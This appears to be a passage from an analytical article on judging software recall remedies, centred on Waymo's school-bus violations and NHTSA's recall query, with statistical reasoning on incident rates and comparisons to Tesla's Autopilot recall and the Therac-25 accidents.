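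In that case the car did stop and wait, so the November remedy may have worked as designed. But a child at the roadside is in the same danger whether a planning rule or a person in Michigan sends the car forward. NHTSA's investigation covers both, since it includes any passing of a school bus with its stop arm extended. Waymo defined the defect much more narrowly in its recall report. A company can therefore truthfully say it has fixed the defect in its report while its cars go on doing what worried the regulator. The same could happen with a manufacturer that retrained a drowsiness camera on one root cause cluster and announced it had fixed missed drowsiness.

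The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It published its preliminary report on 3 March and later added another Austin violation from 25 March to the investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

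### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. That is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents after it, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

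NHTSA's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of those it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency marked the total confidential. The filing's public table lists only eight traffic citations from the Austin district.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. The agency uses a recall query to collect evidence, so opening one does not mean it has found that the fix failed. The query can end with a demand for a new or wider recall, or with no action.

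### Why "a majority" proves little

NHTSA's statement compares two incident counts without giving the miles driven in each period, so it doesn't show whether the incident rate fell. If a fleet has 10 incidents in 1 million miles before a fix and 15 in 5 million miles afterwards, 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate fell from 10 per million miles to 3. If the fix had changed nothing, a drop that large would happen by chance only about once in 200 times.

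Mileage can also be misleading, because a car can pass a stopped school bus only if it meets one. If most of the extra miles were driven at night and during the summer holidays, the cars might have met no more school buses than before.

| Invented figures | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million miles | 10 | 3 |
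| Stopped school buses encountered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 encounters | 10 | 15 |

The number of incidents hasn't changed, but the cars are now 50% more likely to pass a stopped bus each time they encounter one. The rate per encounter is the better measure because each encounter is a demand in the sense of "probability of failure on demand".

Most of Waymo's incidents could have come after the fix only because that period was longer. If NHTSA's count runs from the start of Austin's school year in August 2025 to the day it opened the query, schools were open for about 13 weeks before 17 November and roughly 36 weeks after it. The number of incidents per school week could have fallen by nearly two-thirds, and most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. If Waymo's cars were also driving more after the fix, the rate per mile could have fallen further.

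Reporting probably changed as well. NHTSA knew of one incident in October 2025. After the publicity, school districts, journalists and the public were looking for Waymo cars near buses, so they would have noticed a larger share of incidents.

This problem affects Austin's own figures less, because the district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024 and went back through the earlier footage. It recorded 19 violations in about 12 and a half weeks up to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. It recorded five more by mid-January, in what was probably about five and a half weeks of school, or 0.9 a week. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five. The figures are consistent with a fix that did nothing or one that prevented most violations, but they rule out one that prevented all of them.

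Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March would be much stronger evidence. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the start of April and the opening of the query, and at the autumn 2025 rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. If the district was still filming and ticketing as before, the absence of citations can't be luck.

NHTSA and Waymo could therefore both be right. Most of the incidents may have come after 17 November, with those in Austin concentrated between December and March, and the cars may have behaved well since. But that would be weak evidence that the November remedy worked, because Waymo kept changing the software and a later change might have caused the improvement. NHTSA is also counting incidents, and citations miss those that no bus camera recorded.

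The published counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped school bus illegally. Austin's drivers do so a little over 7,000 times a year, compared with Waymo's 24 violations. But Waymo's cars are a small share of the city's traffic, and nobody has published how many stopped buses either group met. An assistant police chief for the district said in The Texas Tribune that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Because the whole fleet of about 3,000 cars runs nearly the same software, a successful fix should improve every car at once, and if the fix fails, they all keep the same fault.

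### The data that would settle it

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, the agency asked Waymo for much of what it would need. The answers were due on 20 January 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs:

- the number of stopped school buses the cars met on each software version, in each city
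- the version each car was running at the time of its incident
- the cause of each incident, such as a wrong decision to move, unrecognised lights or a remote assistant's mistake
- the way each incident came to light, so that better reporting doesn't look like worse driving
- the date and purpose of every later change to the software
- the results of running the old and new software on recordings of the same encounters.

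The first item is the most important, and NHTSA didn't quite ask for it in its letter. The agency requested the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but as one total per vehicle. Most of these cars ran both the faulty software and the remedy, so a single total doesn't show how many encounters came before the fix and how many came after. Waymo can probably supply separate counts. According to its recall report, its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, so the company was already measuring a rate of some kind.

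The last item would allow a paired comparison like the one for two versions of a driver camera. It also avoids the problem of growing mileage, because both versions are tested on the same buses. But a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

A track test would help too, though the December session was too short to prove much. Even if each of the two cars had met a bus every two minutes for four hours, there would have been only 240 encounters. If the cars had handled all of them correctly, that would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 1.2% for those seven buses in that lot.

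Until such data are available, a company can reduce the risk by limiting where its cars go. When a different problem arose on freeways in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during school travel hours, and Waymo refused. Waymo could argue that its cars were safer than the human drivers who would have replaced them, but it would need the encounter data to support that too.

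### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It issued a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the update was adequate, and tested the fix itself.

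Part of NHTSA's reason, as with Waymo, was that it had identified 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. Twenty crashes among two million cars is weak evidence of whether the remedy worked, since an effective one could still leave some crashes. But NHTSA had also tested cars before and after the update. With the driver-monitoring camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings began. That result doesn't depend on mileage or on who reports crashes, and it identifies a specific condition that the update may not have addressed. The agency also objected that owners had to switch on part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily switch it off again.

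Tesla's remedy is harder to judge than Waymo's in one respect, because it works only if drivers respond to the warnings. A track test can show when an alarm sounds, but not whether drivers still respond after hearing it many times. The query was still open in 2025, more than a year after it began.

### The Therac-25

The best-known medical case is much older and involved ordinary software. In July 1985 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, a massive overdose. The company couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch, so it changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described what followed in their 1993 investigation of the accidents.

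In March and April 1986 the machine gave overdoses to two patients in Tyler, Texas, and both died. The cause was a programming error, unrelated to the switch, that appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. The FDA declared the machine defective, demanded a plan to correct it, and repeatedly sent the company's proposals back with questions. In January 1987, while the FDA and the company were still discussing the plan, a second programming error caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The FDA then recommended that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment until the company had made permanent changes.
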